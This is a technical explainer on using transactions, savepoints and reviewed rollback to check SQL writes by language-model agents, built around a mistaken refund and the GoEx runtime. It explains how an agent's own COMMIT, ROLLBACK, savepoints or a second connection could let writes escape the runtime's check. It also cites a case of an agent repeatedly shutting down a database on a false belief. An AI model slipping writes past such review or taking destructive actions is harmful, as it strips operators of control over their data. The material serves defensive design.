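# Database transactions, savepoints and rollback for writes by language-model agents

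## How a transaction can hold an agent's writes for checking

A database transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. A program opens a transaction, makes its changes, and then either commits them, which makes them permanent and visible to everyone else, or rolls them back, which discards them. Banks and shops have relied on transactions for decades, mostly to keep a crash or a clash between two users from leaving their records half changed. Companies now let language models write to their databases, and a transaction lets ordinary software check a model's changes before committing them.

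An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until a task is done. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, write one step of the loop as a triple, *r* = (*c*, *a*, *f*), where *c* is the context (the text the model works from, including its list of tools), *a* is the action (a call to one of those tools), and *f* is the feedback from that call. When the tool is a database, the action is written in SQL, the language used to query and change relational databases, and the feedback is rows, a count or an error message. The feedback becomes part of the next step's context.

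The model produces text, and the software around it, called the runtime, sends that text to the database over a connection. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes GoEx, a research runtime built at Berkeley. The model receives the schema (the list of tables and columns) and proposes a statement, and GoEx executes it with credentials that stay on the user's machine. The runtime, rather than the model, can therefore decide when a transaction begins and how it ends.

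Holding an agent's writes for checking is useful because an agent that writes its own SQL bypasses application code, the programs that normally stand between users and tables. Most business rules are in that code. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) gave two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, the schema of a small teaching database and asked for SQL to make particular changes. The changes were subject to six rules that the schema did not declare, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. Each model wrote SQL five times for each rule, and the SQL contained no checks in any of the 60 trials. This is perhaps unsurprising, since nobody had told the models the rules, but an agent given only a schema and a task would not normally know such rules either.

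### BEGIN, COMMIT, ROLLBACK

In SQL, the command BEGIN opens a transaction, COMMIT makes its changes permanent, and ROLLBACK discards them. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* uses the standard example of a bank transfer. Moving $100 from Alice to Bob takes four updates, two to the customers' balances and two to their branches' totals, and the bank wants either all four to take effect or none.

A statement sent without a BEGIN still runs in a transaction. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, adds an implicit BEGIN before the statement and, if it succeeds, an implicit COMMIT after it. This behavior, called autocommit, is convenient for people but dangerous for agents, because the change is already permanent by the time the runtime receives the number of rows changed.

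Databases with transactions provide four guarantees, known by the acronym ACID, which comes from a 1983 paper by Theo Haerder and Andreas Reuter. Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that the rules declared in the database hold before and after the transaction. Isolation means that a transaction's partial changes are not visible to others running at the same time. Durability means that committed changes survive a crash. PostgreSQL, for example, writes them to a log on disk before it reports the commit as complete.

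For the purpose of checking an agent, atomicity and isolation do most of the work. Atomicity guarantees that a discarded change leaves no fragments in the tables, and isolation keeps the change away from everyone else while the check runs. Consistency promises less than its name suggests, since it extends only to rules that somebody has declared. And durability works against the agent's owner as soon as a bad change commits: the database will preserve a mistake as faithfully as anything else. (Sun and colleagues stretch all four properties to cover an agent's whole task, files and outside services included. Here ACID has its older sense, a promise about a database.)

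### A refund that goes wrong

The example used throughout is a subscription business whose billing program retries failed card payments. On 3 March the program retried 12 payments that had gone through, so 12 customers paid $40 twice. An employee asks an agent to refund the duplicates, which total $480. The company lets the agent refund up to $500 in one task. The table `payments` has one row per charge, and a separate payout program sends money back to the customer for every row whose status is `refunded`.

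The agent should pick out the $40 retries of 3 March. It writes this:

```sql
UPDATE payments
SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
WHERE  source = 'retry'
  AND  amount = 40.00
  AND  status = 'paid';
-- missing:  AND paid_on = DATE '2026-03-03'
```

Without the date, the statement matches the rows for all 4,180 of the $40 retries the company has ever collected, worth $167,200. All but 12 of the customers owed the money.

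Under autocommit, the database would make the change permanent at once, and the payout program would start paying. Suppose instead that the runtime sends BEGIN before the agent's statement. PostgreSQL executes the update and returns `UPDATE 4180`. The runtime compares the 4,180 updated rows with the 12 in the employee's request and, because the numbers differ, sends ROLLBACK, which restores every row's old status. The payout program reads the table over its own connection, so it never reads the uncommitted changes and pays none of the wrong refunds.

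This takes very little code. Peewee's *Transactions*, the documentation of a Python library for databases, describes a block that commits if the program leaves it normally and rolls back if an unhandled error does. A runtime could hold the refund like this:

```python
with db.atomic():
    result = db.execute_sql(agent_sql)
    if result.rowcount != 12:
        raise WrongRowCount(result.rowcount)
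```

A second such block inside the first becomes a savepoint, a mark to which the runtime can roll back while keeping the earlier changes. The runtime has to refuse any COMMIT in the model's own SQL, because a COMMIT would end the transaction before the check. The expected row count, 12, also has to come from a source other than the model. If the runtime gets the count from the agent, and the agent gets it by running a SELECT with the same faulty condition, the count will be 4,180 and the check will pass.

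### How the database discards changes

A database can change 4,180 rows and then undo the changes because it keeps the old data for as long as it might be needed.

PostgreSQL holds a transaction's writes as separate row versions. Tom Lane, a long-standing PostgreSQL developer, explains in a mailing-list reply on atomicity that a transaction doesn't overwrite existing rows. It marks each old version as provisionally outdated and inserts a new version, labelling both with the transaction's number. Other transactions ignore these marks and new versions until the commit. *Transaction Processing in PostgreSQL* (Lane, 2000) explains how thousands of changes can take effect at once. The database keeps two status bits for each transaction, which record whether it is in progress, committed or aborted, and it commits the transaction by setting them to "committed". A rollback sets them to "aborted"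 without revisiting any rows, so discarding 4,180 changes is about as quick as discarding 12. The dead versions take up disk space until a cleaning process removes them.

InnoDB, MySQL's default storage engine, instead updates the row in place, after first writing what it needs to restore the earlier content to an undo log. According to MySQL's *InnoDB Multi-Versioning*, every row carries a seven-byte pointer to its undo record. A rollback uses these records to rebuild the rows, so a large rollback takes substantial work. The log also lets other users read the earlier version of a row while a transaction is changing it. MySQL advises programs to commit regularly, because the engine cannot discard undo records that an open transaction might still need, and the log can outgrow its storage.

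With either design, undoing writes takes little work while the transaction is open. After the commit, the engine no longer needs the old versions and can delete them. ROLLBACK can no longer undo the writes, so recovery requires restoring a backup or making a new change that reverses the old one.

### Who can read the changes, and who has to wait

While the refund transaction is open, the runtime's connection reads 4,180 refunded rows in the `payments` table, and every other connection reads the table as it was. Documentation from Appwrite, a software company, shows the effect with a mistaken DELETE on a table of two accounts. A count inside the transaction returns 0, and a count after ROLLBACK returns 2. A reviewer who opens the usual payments dashboard won't see the pending refunds, so any check of them has to run through the connection that made them.

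Databases use locks to keep two transactions from changing the same row at once. A lock is a claim on a row or table that makes conflicting transactions wait. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* sets out the rules. An UPDATE locks each row it changes. Other transactions can still read that row, but they can't change it until the first transaction commits or rolls back. The UPDATE also takes a weak lock on the whole table, which still lets other transactions change other rows. DROP TABLE, TRUNCATE (which empties a table) and many forms of ALTER TABLE take a much stronger lock that blocks all other use of the table, including reads.

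A transaction normally keeps its locks until it ends. In the refund case, no other transaction can change any of the 4,180 payments while the check runs, though only 12 of them were relevant to the task. If two transactions each wait for a row that the other has locked, PostgreSQL detects the deadlock and aborts one of them. Otherwise, a transaction can wait indefinitely for a lock by default. PostgreSQL's documentation calls it a bad idea to hold transactions open for long, "e.g., while waiting for user input". Comparing a row count takes the runtime well under a millisecond, but waiting for a model to think between statements or for a person to respond can hold the locks much longer.

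Locks stop two transactions from overwriting each other's rows, while the isolation level determines which version of the data each transaction reads. A check's reliability depends on that version. The isolation level is the setting that controls how far concurrent transactions can affect one another. The SQL standard defines four levels, of which PostgreSQL implements three distinct ones. The definitions below follow PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* and use the term "snapshot" for the version of the data, fixed at one moment, that a statement or transaction reads.

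Under read committed, PostgreSQL's default isolation level, each statement reads a new snapshot of the data committed before it began, plus the transaction's own earlier changes. The same query can therefore return different results within one transaction if another transaction commits in between.

Under repeatable read, which PostgreSQL implements as snapshot isolation, every statement in the transaction reads the same snapshot, taken at the first statement. If the transaction tries to change a row that another transaction has changed and committed since that snapshot, the database stops it with an error, and the program has to start the transaction again.

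Under serializable isolation, the transactions that commit have the same outcome as if they had run one after another in some order. PostgreSQL tracks which transactions have read data that others were writing, and aborts a transaction with an error when the pattern of reads and writes might not match any such order.

The difference between the last two levels, repeatable read and serializable, matters for checking. Suppose that the $500 limit applied to all refunds in a day, and that two agents worked at once, each refunding a different set of 12 payments. Each runtime adds up the day's refunds before committing. Each gets a total of $480, because the other's rows are still uncommitted, and each commits. The company has refunded $960, although both checks passed. Repeatable read allows both commits because the two transactions didn't change any of the same rows. Under serializable, one of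 the transactions fails, and when it is retried, its check finds a total of $960 and rolls it back. Every program that uses serializable therefore has to be ready to retry, sometimes after a conflict that would have done no harm.

### Kinds of pre-commit check

A pre-commit check tests the uncommitted result to decide whether to commit or roll back. The simplest check is the row count, which the database already reports. The count can be incomplete: when a DELETE on one table cascades into others, PostgreSQL counts only the rows of the table named in the statement. But it still catches a missing WHERE condition, which is the classic accident, as well as a write that unexpectedly changes no rows. When Kalumin and Deshpande repeated their 60 trials with all six rules spelled out in the prompt, the most common response, in 40 trials, was to add a condition to the write so that a forbidden change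 would affect zero rows. Because such a statement raises no error, a runtime that rolls back only on errors would commit the empty change, and the agent could then report success. A runtime that checks for an expected count of 12 rows would detect the mismatch and roll back.

Constraints are rules declared in the database itself, so unlike checks in the runtime, they apply to every writer. A constraint can require that a column is never empty, that no two rows share a value, or that a payment refers to an existing customer. It usually cannot limit a total across rows, because in PostgreSQL, as in most databases, a CHECK constraint applies to one row at a time. If the company declared that no refund may exceed $500, all 4,180 rows would satisfy the rule, at $40 each. The SQL standard has included a command for rules across many rows and tables, CREATE ASSERTION, since 1992, but Kalumin and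 Deshpande know of only one major database that supports it, Oracle 26ai, with significant limitations. They built a PostgreSQL extension that keeps compact indexes for such rules. It is promising, but the prototype works only if every writer calls its functions, and an agent that sends a plain UPDATE bypasses them.

Constraints also differ in when the database tests them. According to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS*, CHECK and NOT NULL constraints are tested as each row changes, while uniqueness and foreign-key constraints can be declared deferrable, which allows the database to test them at commit instead. Deferral is useful to an agent that works in several steps, because it may have to break a rule temporarily, for example by entering a payment before the customer it belongs to. However, the violation then appears only at COMMIT, after every other check has passed and perhaps after a person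 has approved the result. It is therefore sensible for the runtime to send `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE`, which runs the postponed tests immediately, before it asks for anyone's judgement.

Queries over the uncommitted state can express nearly anything that SQL can. The $500 limit, which defeats a CHECK constraint, takes one line: `SELECT sum(amount) FROM payments WHERE refund_task = 71` returns 167,200. A more searching query tests what the task was actually about. Each refunded row should have a twin, another payment of the same amount by the same customer on the same day:

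```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM   payments r
WHERE  r.refund_task = 71
  AND  NOT EXISTS (
         SELECT 1 FROM payments p
         WHERE  p.customer_id = r.customer_id
           AND  p.paid_on     = r.paid_on
           AND  p.amount      = r.amount
           AND  p.status      = 'paid'
           AND  p.id         <> r.id);
```

The answer should be 0. For the agent's update it is 4,168.

Kalumin and Deshpande give some reason not to leave such queries to the model that makes the change. In 15 of the trials with stated rules, the model wrote a proper test that raised an error on a violation, but most such tests are open to the same race as the two refunds above unless the transaction is serializable or takes suitable locks. Only one response in 60 used serializable transactions with retries. Some of the others locked whole tables instead, and one locked seven of the schema's eight tables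 to insert a single row. Four more had no check at all, whether or not rules were stated, and one was empty.

The last kind of check is review by a person. Patil and colleagues argue that people judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. The refund example supports this, since a reviewer is much more likely to notice 4,180 refunds in place of 12 than a missing line in a WHERE clause. In one of its two database modes, GoEx therefore keeps the transaction open, and its locks in place, until the user chooses to commit or undo.

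A check catches only the errors it tests for. Suppose the agent had remembered the date but written 3 April, and 12 customers happened to have a $40 retry that day too. The row count would be 12 and the sum $480, so both checks would pass and the company would refund the wrong 12 people. The twin query would catch this error because those customers paid only once, but it would miss a refund to a customer the support desk had already repaid by bank transfer, since the table doesn't record that. Someone has to anticipate each kind of error, or else look at the rows and recognise the mistake.

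### What a rollback leaves in place

Even a timely rollback does not restore everything. The smallest exception is the counters, called sequences, that PostgreSQL uses to assign identity numbers. PostgreSQL does not take back a number when the transaction that drew it aborts, because doing so would make transactions wait for one another's numbers. If the agent had also inserted 4,180 rows into a table of refunds, numbered from 901, the next refund after the rollback would be number 5,081. Such gaps are mostly harmless. Resetting a counter is worse, because a rollback does not undo that either, and a counter that an agent has set back to 1 will start to produce numbers already in use. Schema changes are a larger exception, because some databases commit them immediately, even inside a transaction.

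Rollback also undoes only changes made in the database. If the agent emailed customers between its UPDATE and the runtime's ROLLBACK, those emails remain sent. *Cordon* (2026), a design for transactions over an agent's tool calls, therefore guarantees rollback only for local state that it can recover. It holds external effects until the commit, and once an effect has left the system, the only options are to record it and compensate for it.

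After a rollback, the model's context still contains the UPDATE and the database's reply, 4,180 rows, although the change no longer exists. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the agent's context and the state of the world as separate kinds of state that roll back separately. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) gives an example in which only the state of the world is restored. An agent that manages cloud servers wrongly concludes from a network fault that a database has crashed, and shuts it down. The operators restore the database. When the agent resumes, it reads in its context that the database has crashed and shuts it down again.

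The proposed remedies differ. *Revisable by Design* would cut the context back to an earlier point, and *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* would remove the false belief along with whatever the agent had derived from it. *Planarian* (2026) keeps the context and adds a notice of the rollback that describes the restored state and how earlier attempts turned out. Sun and colleagues keep failed attempts out of the agent's memory but pass the reason for the failure on to the next attempt. For the refund, at least, not telling the agent about the rollback is the worst choice, since the agent may tell the employee that the customers have their money. Removing the whole episode from the context is not much better, because a model with the same context as before may well write the same UPDATE again. The agent needs a one-line message from the runtime that the statement changed 4,180 rows, the task called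 for 12, and the change has been rolled back.

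## GoEx: a transaction kept open until a person approves

GoEx leaves the decision to roll back to a person, whereas the runtime in the refund example counted the rows and sent the ROLLBACK itself. Patil and colleagues published the design in April 2024 as an early proposal to build undo and damage confinement into the runtime that executes a model's actions. Undo reverses an action that turns out to be wrong. For actions that nobody can undo, damage confinement limits in advance the harm an agent can do. In their example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the model access to a bank account.

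Undo existed as a general service before GoEx. Brown and Patterson built an email store, described in *Undo for Operators*, that logged users' requests before they entered the system, so that its human operators could recover from their own mistakes. GoEx applied the idea to a model's mistakes.

### Judging the result instead of the code

Usually a person reads the model's code and then lets it run, which Patil and colleagues call pre-facto validation. They propose post-facto validation, in which the runtime executes the code first and the person judges the outcome. Their reason is that results are easier to judge than code. Patil's lecture *Teaching LLMs to Use Tools at Scale* (2024) puts this as a slogan: "Humans are good discriminators, LLMs are good generators".

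The argument depends on being able to undo an action, because a person judges it only after it has happened. The person must also see the outcome in time. In the lecture's example, an online order goes through a cart, a checkout, a fraud check and a dispatch, and the user sees only the final result. By then, several later steps may depend on an early mistake.

Patil and colleagues say that tasting a cake is better than checking its recipe, but they offer audit reports as a counterexample, where it may be better to check the process. The difference seems to be whether the result alone is enough to judge its quality. Tasting a cake shows whether it is good, but a clean audit report looks the same whether or not anyone examined the accounts.

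Some database writes are easier to check by their results than others. A reviewer can easily see that 4,180 refunds is too many. But if an agent fills a table with last year's revenue by region, a faulty query may produce figures as plausible as the right ones, and the reviewer has to read the query or work out the figures another way. Patil and colleagues think that checking results suits most of the settings they have in mind. They may be right, but they ran no experiment to test this, and they admit that their advocacy is "somewhat philosophical".

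### Versioning and reversal

GoEx's DBManager component manages the database connection, and the user chooses one of two policies for undoing changes made by the model's SQL.

The first policy, versioning, keeps the transaction and its locks open until the user chooses commit or undo. The database undoes the change with a rollback, so the undo works no matter how wrong the model's interpretation of the change was.

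The user may also decide based on outdated information. The locks keep other transactions from altering the changed rows during the review, but other data can still change. If the support desk repays one of the 12 customers by bank transfer and records it in another table, the user may approve a refund that is now a duplicate.

Under the second policy, reversal, the change takes effect immediately. GoEx gives the model its original SQL and the schema, and asks for a second statement that would undo the first. The change stays unless the user wants it undone, in which case GoEx runs the second statement as a new write.

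GoEx tests the undo statement in a container, an isolated environment away from the real data. Copying a whole database into the container would take a lot of resources, so the model also writes a minimal database that fits the schema. GoEx runs the change and then the undo on this small database, and tells the user whether the undo worked. The resources needed for the test don't depend on the size of the real database. The test for files is more realistic because GoEx copies the actual directory into the container and tries the change and the undo on the copy.

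| | Versioning | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The change becomes permanent | when the user commits | immediately |
| Other users meanwhile read | the old data | the new data |
| Other writers to the same rows | wait for the user's decision | carry on |
| If the runtime crashes before the decision | the database rolls back | the change stays |
| Undo relies on | old data kept by the database | SQL written by the model |

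Reversal is attractive when many people write to the same tables, because nobody has to wait for a reviewer. It also works on databases that have no transactions. But it relies on a model to work out how to undo the write, rather than on the database's guarantee, and the model can be wrong even when its SQL looks correct.

### An undo statement that cannot recover the old values

The undo statement for the refund that went wrong would be easy to write. The faulty UPDATE's WHERE clause matched only `paid` rows, so setting the rows of task 71 back to `paid` would repair the table. But it would not recover any money that the payout program had sent before the user looked at the result.

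The table itself comes to harm when the old values differ. Suppose that the agent gets the date right this time but leaves out the condition on status:

```sql
UPDATE payments
SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
WHERE  source = 'retry'
  AND  amount = 40.00
  AND  paid_on = DATE '2026-03-03';
```

The statement changes 12 rows, as expected. But only nine of those payments were `paid`. Two were `disputed`, because the customers had complained to their banks, and one was already `refunded` under an earlier task, number 58. The model writes the obvious undo:

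```sql
UPDATE payments
SET    status = 'paid', refund_task = NULL
WHERE  refund_task = 71;
```

| Payments | Before | After the update | After the undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | `paid` | `refunded`, task 71 | `paid` |
| 2 | `disputed` | `refunded`, task 71 | `paid` |
| 1 | `refunded`, task 58 | `refunded`, task 71 | `paid` |

The undo also changes 12 rows and raises no error. The table no longer records the two disputes, so the company may never answer the banks. The customer whom task 58 repaid now appears to still be owed $40, and the next attempt at the refund will pay them again. A better undo statement would not help, because the UPDATE overwrote the only copy of the old values that the statement could have read. Under versioning, a ROLLBACK would have restored all 12 rows to their old values.

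The container test would catch the error only if the model had put a `disputed` or `refunded` payment into its miniature database. The model works from the schema, which doesn't show that such payments exist if `status` is an ordinary text column. The same model writes the change, the undo and the test data, so it can easily make the same mistake in all three by assuming that every retry is `paid`.

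Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The model's undo fails the first condition, and the third as well once the payout program has paid. The runtime can meet the first by saving the old values in the same transaction as the change:

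```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;

CREATE TABLE undo_71 AS
SELECT id, status, refund_task
FROM   payments
WHERE  source = 'retry'
  AND  amount = 40.00
  AND  paid_on = DATE '2026-03-03';

-- the agent's UPDATE goes here

COMMIT;
```

The undo then copies each row's own values back:

```sql
UPDATE payments p
SET    status = u.status, refund_task = u.refund_task
FROM   undo_71 u
WHERE  p.id = u.id
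  AND  p.status = 'refunded'
  AND  p.refund_task = 71;
```

Repeatable read gives the saved copy and the UPDATE the same snapshot, so no other transaction's status change can come between them. The last two conditions of the undo make it skip any payment whose status or task somebody has changed since.

Those two conditions guard against a failure that Waghmare and Sufi produced on purpose. In a small SQLite database, they created a table through an agent's tool, let a second writer add a row, and then undid the creation by dropping the table. This also deleted the second writer's row, and the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A test that compares only the database's starting and ending states would count this as a perfect undo. GoEx's container has no second writer, so its test cannot detect the problem.

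Patil and colleagues suggest commands for trying out GoEx. One is a request of this type, to create a table of users, and the natural undo is to drop the table. Another adds 500 to everyone's balance. Subtracting 500 reverses this without saved values, even if the balances have changed since, but a user who joined after the addition would lose 500 they never received.

GoEx keeps a table of actions and their reverses for calls to web services such as Slack, a workplace chat program. When an action is missing from the table, the model proposes a reverse, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe their philosophy as letting the model be "wrong at most once". That one error still affects somebody's real data, however, and what GoEx recorded may not apply to the next call. As they point out, deleting a Slack message is not automatically the reverse of sending one, because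 the delete call may take the number of messages as an argument. The approach suits SQL even less, because an agent rarely writes the same statement twice and the same undo can work on some rows and fail on others.

Developers can instead fill the table in advance with reverse actions they vouch for, and some later designs rely on people in this way. *NaSh* (2025) would have each service's developers write the undo routine and state its time limit. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses human-written relations between actions and their reverses, and ignores model-drafted ones until someone promotes them. Even then, it treats the resulting undo sequence as a hypothesis, not as proof that recovery will succeed.

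### Who holds the right to commit

Versioning protects the data only if the transaction can't commit without the user's approval. This is why DBManager, not the model, holds the connection and the password. A model with the password could open a second connection, and its writes there would commit outside the transaction under review. Programmers have a similar convention for ordinary code. In the mailing-list discussion *Python DB API*, Cerutti (2017) advises calling commit directly only if you also called begin directly.

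The runtime also has to keep the model's own SQL from ending the transaction. Searching the SQL for the word COMMIT is not enough, because PostgreSQL treats END as the same command.

ROLLBACK is dangerous too, even when an agent sends it only to recover from an error. After an error inside a transaction, PostgreSQL rejects every further statement until it receives a rollback, so an agent may send ROLLBACK, correct its UPDATE and try again. But the ROLLBACK closes the transaction that the runtime opened, so the second UPDATE runs under autocommit and becomes permanent before anyone has seen it.

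It is safer for the runtime to accept one statement at a time, from a short list of permitted types, and to send every BEGIN, COMMIT and ROLLBACK itself. The agent can still request a rollback. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), it does this through a tool whose only input is a reason, and calling the tool cannot directly change the environment. A request to commit can work the same way. Once the user starts reviewing the result, the runtime should also refuse further writes from the model. Otherwise, the user may approve one state of the data and commit another.

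A transaction wrapper needs a restricted database role behind it because the wrapper does not enforce permissions. The documentation of a library for model-written SQL, listed on The Ruby Toolbox, also advises using such a role.

### Damage confinement by keyword

For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, GoEx limits which credentials the model's code receives. It searches the user's request for the name of a service, takes the matching credentials from the user's local store, and runs the code in a container with those credentials. For a request to send a Slack message, the code receives the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials.

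This is sensible but limited, because the matching is only a substring check. "Email Dana a summary of why we left Slack" would unlock Slack, though the task doesn't need it. If the check ignores capitalization, a request to remind someone to stop slacking would also unlock Slack. "Tell the team I'm running late" doesn't mention a service, so it unlocks nothing. Patil and colleagues invite developers to replace the check with a better one.

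Even a correct match selects a whole service, so code that only needs to read one message receives a token that may also allow it to post and delete. Users can limit this by granting fewer permissions, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. The released package hides access tokens from the model, but if a user adds a plain API key for some other service, GoEx passes the key to the model in the prompt.

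Progent, a later system covered in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), applies explicit privilege rules to each tool call instead of looking for names in the request. It can narrow an agent's privileges automatically but needs approval to widen them.

Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no measured rates of error or damage. Patil's doctoral dissertation, *Teaching Large Language Models to Use Tools at Scale* (2024), adds an evaluation, mostly of permissions. Patil compiled 2,790 requests, covering 250 services and 595 kinds of permission, and had models choose the calls and permissions for each. GPT-4 asked for more permission than the task required in 22.9% of cases when it was given two fixed examples and no documentation. That rate fell to 0.5% when the prompt included the service's documentation and GoEx kept the permissions on which ten answers agreed most. With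 the same method, the rate was 2.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 1.1% for Mistral Large.

These figures assume that the user approves every permission the model requests, so they measure only how well the model limits its own requests. They are encouraging, and today's models would probably do better than those of early 2024. But an agent can still take the wrong action with the right permission. For example, an agent with only the permission it needs to refund 12 payments can use it to refund 4,180.

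Patil also measured the delay that GoEx added to six tasks, such as sending a Slack message or starting a cloud server. The average delay ranged from 0.1% to 22%. None of the six tasks involved undoing a change to a database. Nobody has measured how often a model's undo statement restores the data in GoEx, or how often the container test passes one that doesn't. Few other projects have built a rollback mechanism of any kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found one in only 27 of 435 works.

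## A refund task with a savepoint before every step

Under GoEx's versioning policy, the user can only commit or undo the whole transaction. That works well for a task with a single write. When a task takes several statements and only the last one goes wrong, a full rollback also discards the correct ones, and the agent has to repeat them, perhaps with new mistakes. With a savepoint before each step, the runtime can undo only the step that failed.

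Refunding the 12 duplicate charges becomes a task of this kind if the company keeps more detailed records. Suppose the database also has a `refunds` table, with one row per refund, and a `balance` column in `customers` that records what the company owes each customer. The payout program still pays out every payment marked `refunded`, and then subtracts the amount from the customer's balance. Task 71 now requires the agent to take three steps: insert 12 refund rows, add $40 to each of 12 balances, and mark 12 payments as refunded.

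### The task, command by command

The runtime sends BEGIN, the savepoints and COMMIT. The agent writes only the INSERT and the UPDATEs. The comments show PostgreSQL's replies, which end in the number of rows affected.

```sql
BEGIN;

SAVEPOINT step_1;
INSERT INTO refunds (payment_id, customer_id, amount, task)
SELECT id, customer_id, amount, 71
FROM   payments
WHERE  source = 'retry'
  AND  amount = 40.00
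  AND  status = 'paid'
  AND  paid_on = DATE '2026-03-03';       -- INSERT 0 12

SAVEPOINT step_2;
UPDATE customers c
SET    balance = c.balance + r.amount
FROM   refunds r
WHERE  r.customer_id = c.id
  AND  r.task = 71;                       -- UPDATE 12

SAVEPOINT step_3;
UPDATE payments
SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
WHERE  source = 'retry'
  AND  amount = 40.00
  AND  status = 'paid';                   -- UPDATE 4180
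```

In step 3 the agent has left out the date again. The runtime expected 12 rows, so it undoes the step and tells the agent why:

```sql
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_3;             -- ROLLBACK
```

On its second attempt, the agent uses the list of payments from step 1 instead of describing them afresh:

```sql
UPDATE payments p
SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
FROM   refunds r
WHERE  r.payment_id = p.id
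  AND  r.task = 71
  AND  p.status = 'paid';                 -- UPDATE 12
```

The runtime then runs its final check and sends COMMIT. The table below shows the data as the runtime's own connection reads it. Until the last line, other connections see no refund rows, added balances or marked payments for task 71.

| After this command | Refund rows | Added to balances | Payments marked |
|---|---|---|---|
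| `BEGIN` | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| `SAVEPOINT step_1` | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| `INSERT` into `refunds` | 12 | $0 | 0 |
| `SAVEPOINT step_2` | 12 | $0 | 0 |
| `UPDATE` of `customers` | 12 | $480 | 0 |
| `SAVEPOINT step_3` | 12 | $480 | 0 |
| first `UPDATE` of `payments` | 12 | $480 | 4,180 |
| `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_3` | 12 | $480 | 0 |
| second `UPDATE` of `payments` | 12 | $480 | 12 |
| `COMMIT` | 12 | $480 | 12 |

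The final check has to compare the tables with one another, because each step could pass its own row count while the steps disagree. This query takes every payment marked for the task and looks for its refund row:

```sql
SELECT count(*), count(r.id), sum(r.amount)
FROM   payments p
LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.payment_id = p.id AND r.task = 71
WHERE  p.refund_task = 71;
```

It should return 12, 12 and 480.00. The balances need a different test, since the table holds only the new values. The runtime can read the old balances over a second connection, which still returns the data from before the transaction. The transaction's locks keep anyone else from changing those 12 rows in the meantime, so each customer's old and new balances should differ by exactly $40.

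### What the three savepoint commands do

PostgreSQL's *Subtransactions* explains that SAVEPOINT starts a smaller transaction inside the current one. This changes no data, and PostgreSQL gives the subtransaction its own number when it first writes something. PostgreSQL can therefore discard step 3 as quickly as a whole transaction, by recording one subtransaction as aborted.

ROLLBACK TO discards all changes made since the named savepoint, along with any savepoints set after it. It keeps the named savepoint, so the runtime could have sent the same command again if the agent's second attempt had also been wrong.

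RELEASE removes a savepoint and keeps the changes made since it was set. Those changes then belong to the earlier savepoint's subtransaction, or to the main transaction if there is no earlier savepoint. Releasing `step_2` would also remove `step_3`, because each savepoint is nested inside the ones before it. The runtime could then still undo the credits by rolling back to `step_1`, but that would also undo the refund rows.

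After a savepoint is released, other users still can't see its changes until the main transaction commits, and PostgreSQL discards them if that transaction aborts. If the connection drops after nine of ten steps, the changes from all nine are lost, no matter how many savepoints the runtime released.

Numbered names let the runtime roll back to any savepoint directly. If every savepoint were named `before_step`, PostgreSQL would keep the older ones, but ROLLBACK TO would use only the newest. To undo steps 3 and 2 in turn, the runtime would have to roll back to `before_step`, release it, and roll back to `before_step` again. Without the release, the second rollback would return to the same point as the first. The SQL standard, unlike PostgreSQL, requires the database to destroy the old savepoint when a new one takes its name.

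Reusing a savepoint name can also make an undo fail. Suppose the agent's SQL contained the faulty UPDATE followed by its own `SAVEPOINT step_3`. The runtime's ROLLBACK TO would return to the agent's savepoint, which was set after the UPDATE, and leave all 4,180 rows changed. PostgreSQL would still reply ROLLBACK as usual. The runtime should therefore also refuse SAVEPOINT, RELEASE and ROLLBACK TO from the model, and it can count the marked payments again after each undo to check that it worked.

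### Undo only runs backwards

Suppose the agent had added $4 instead of $40 to each balance in step 2. The row count would still be 12, so the runtime would detect the error only at the final check, after step 3 had succeeded. It couldn't undo step 2 and keep step 3, because rolling back to `step_2` returns the transaction to its state before the credits, when no payments had been marked.

This restriction protects the data, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Step 2 reads the refund rows that step 1 inserted. If the database removed step 1 alone, 12 customers would have credits with no matching refunds. The database doesn't track which statements depend on which, so it can't check whether removing one from the middle would be harmless.

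The runtime can fix the credits in two ways. It can roll back to `step_2`, have the agent write the credits again, and rerun its saved copy of the step 3 statement, which needs no changes here. Or it can let the agent add the missing $36 to each balance. The second way resembles GoEx's reversal policy in relying on the model to write a correct repair, but it is much less risky here because the transaction is still open, no one else has seen the wrong balances, and the final check will run again. Checking each step thoroughly before starting the next takes less work than either repair. In this task, the comparison of balances could have run right after step 2.

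Rolling back to a savepoint does not restore some things, such as sequences. PostgreSQL's *ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT* (2026) describes another exception for cursors, which let a program read a query's result a few rows at a time. If a step fetches the first six payments from a cursor opened earlier, and the runtime then undoes the step, the cursor stays just after the sixth payment. The retry would fetch payments 7 to 12 and skip the first six. Opening the cursor inside the step is safer, because PostgreSQL then closes it on rollback and the retry has to open a new one, which starts from the beginning.

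### Recovering from an SQL error

The agent's first attempt at step 3 was valid SQL with the wrong meaning. Agents also write SQL that fails with an error, for example by referring to a `status` column as `state`. In PostgreSQL, one such error blocks the whole transaction until a rollback.

Without savepoints, a misspelled column name in step 3 would force the agent to roll back the refund rows and the credits too. PostgreSQL's documentation describes `ROLLBACK TO` as the only way to regain control of a transaction aborted by an error, short of rolling it all back. The runtime therefore handles an SQL error the same way it handles a wrong row count. It rolls back to `step_3` and gives the agent the error message, and the agent corrects the name.

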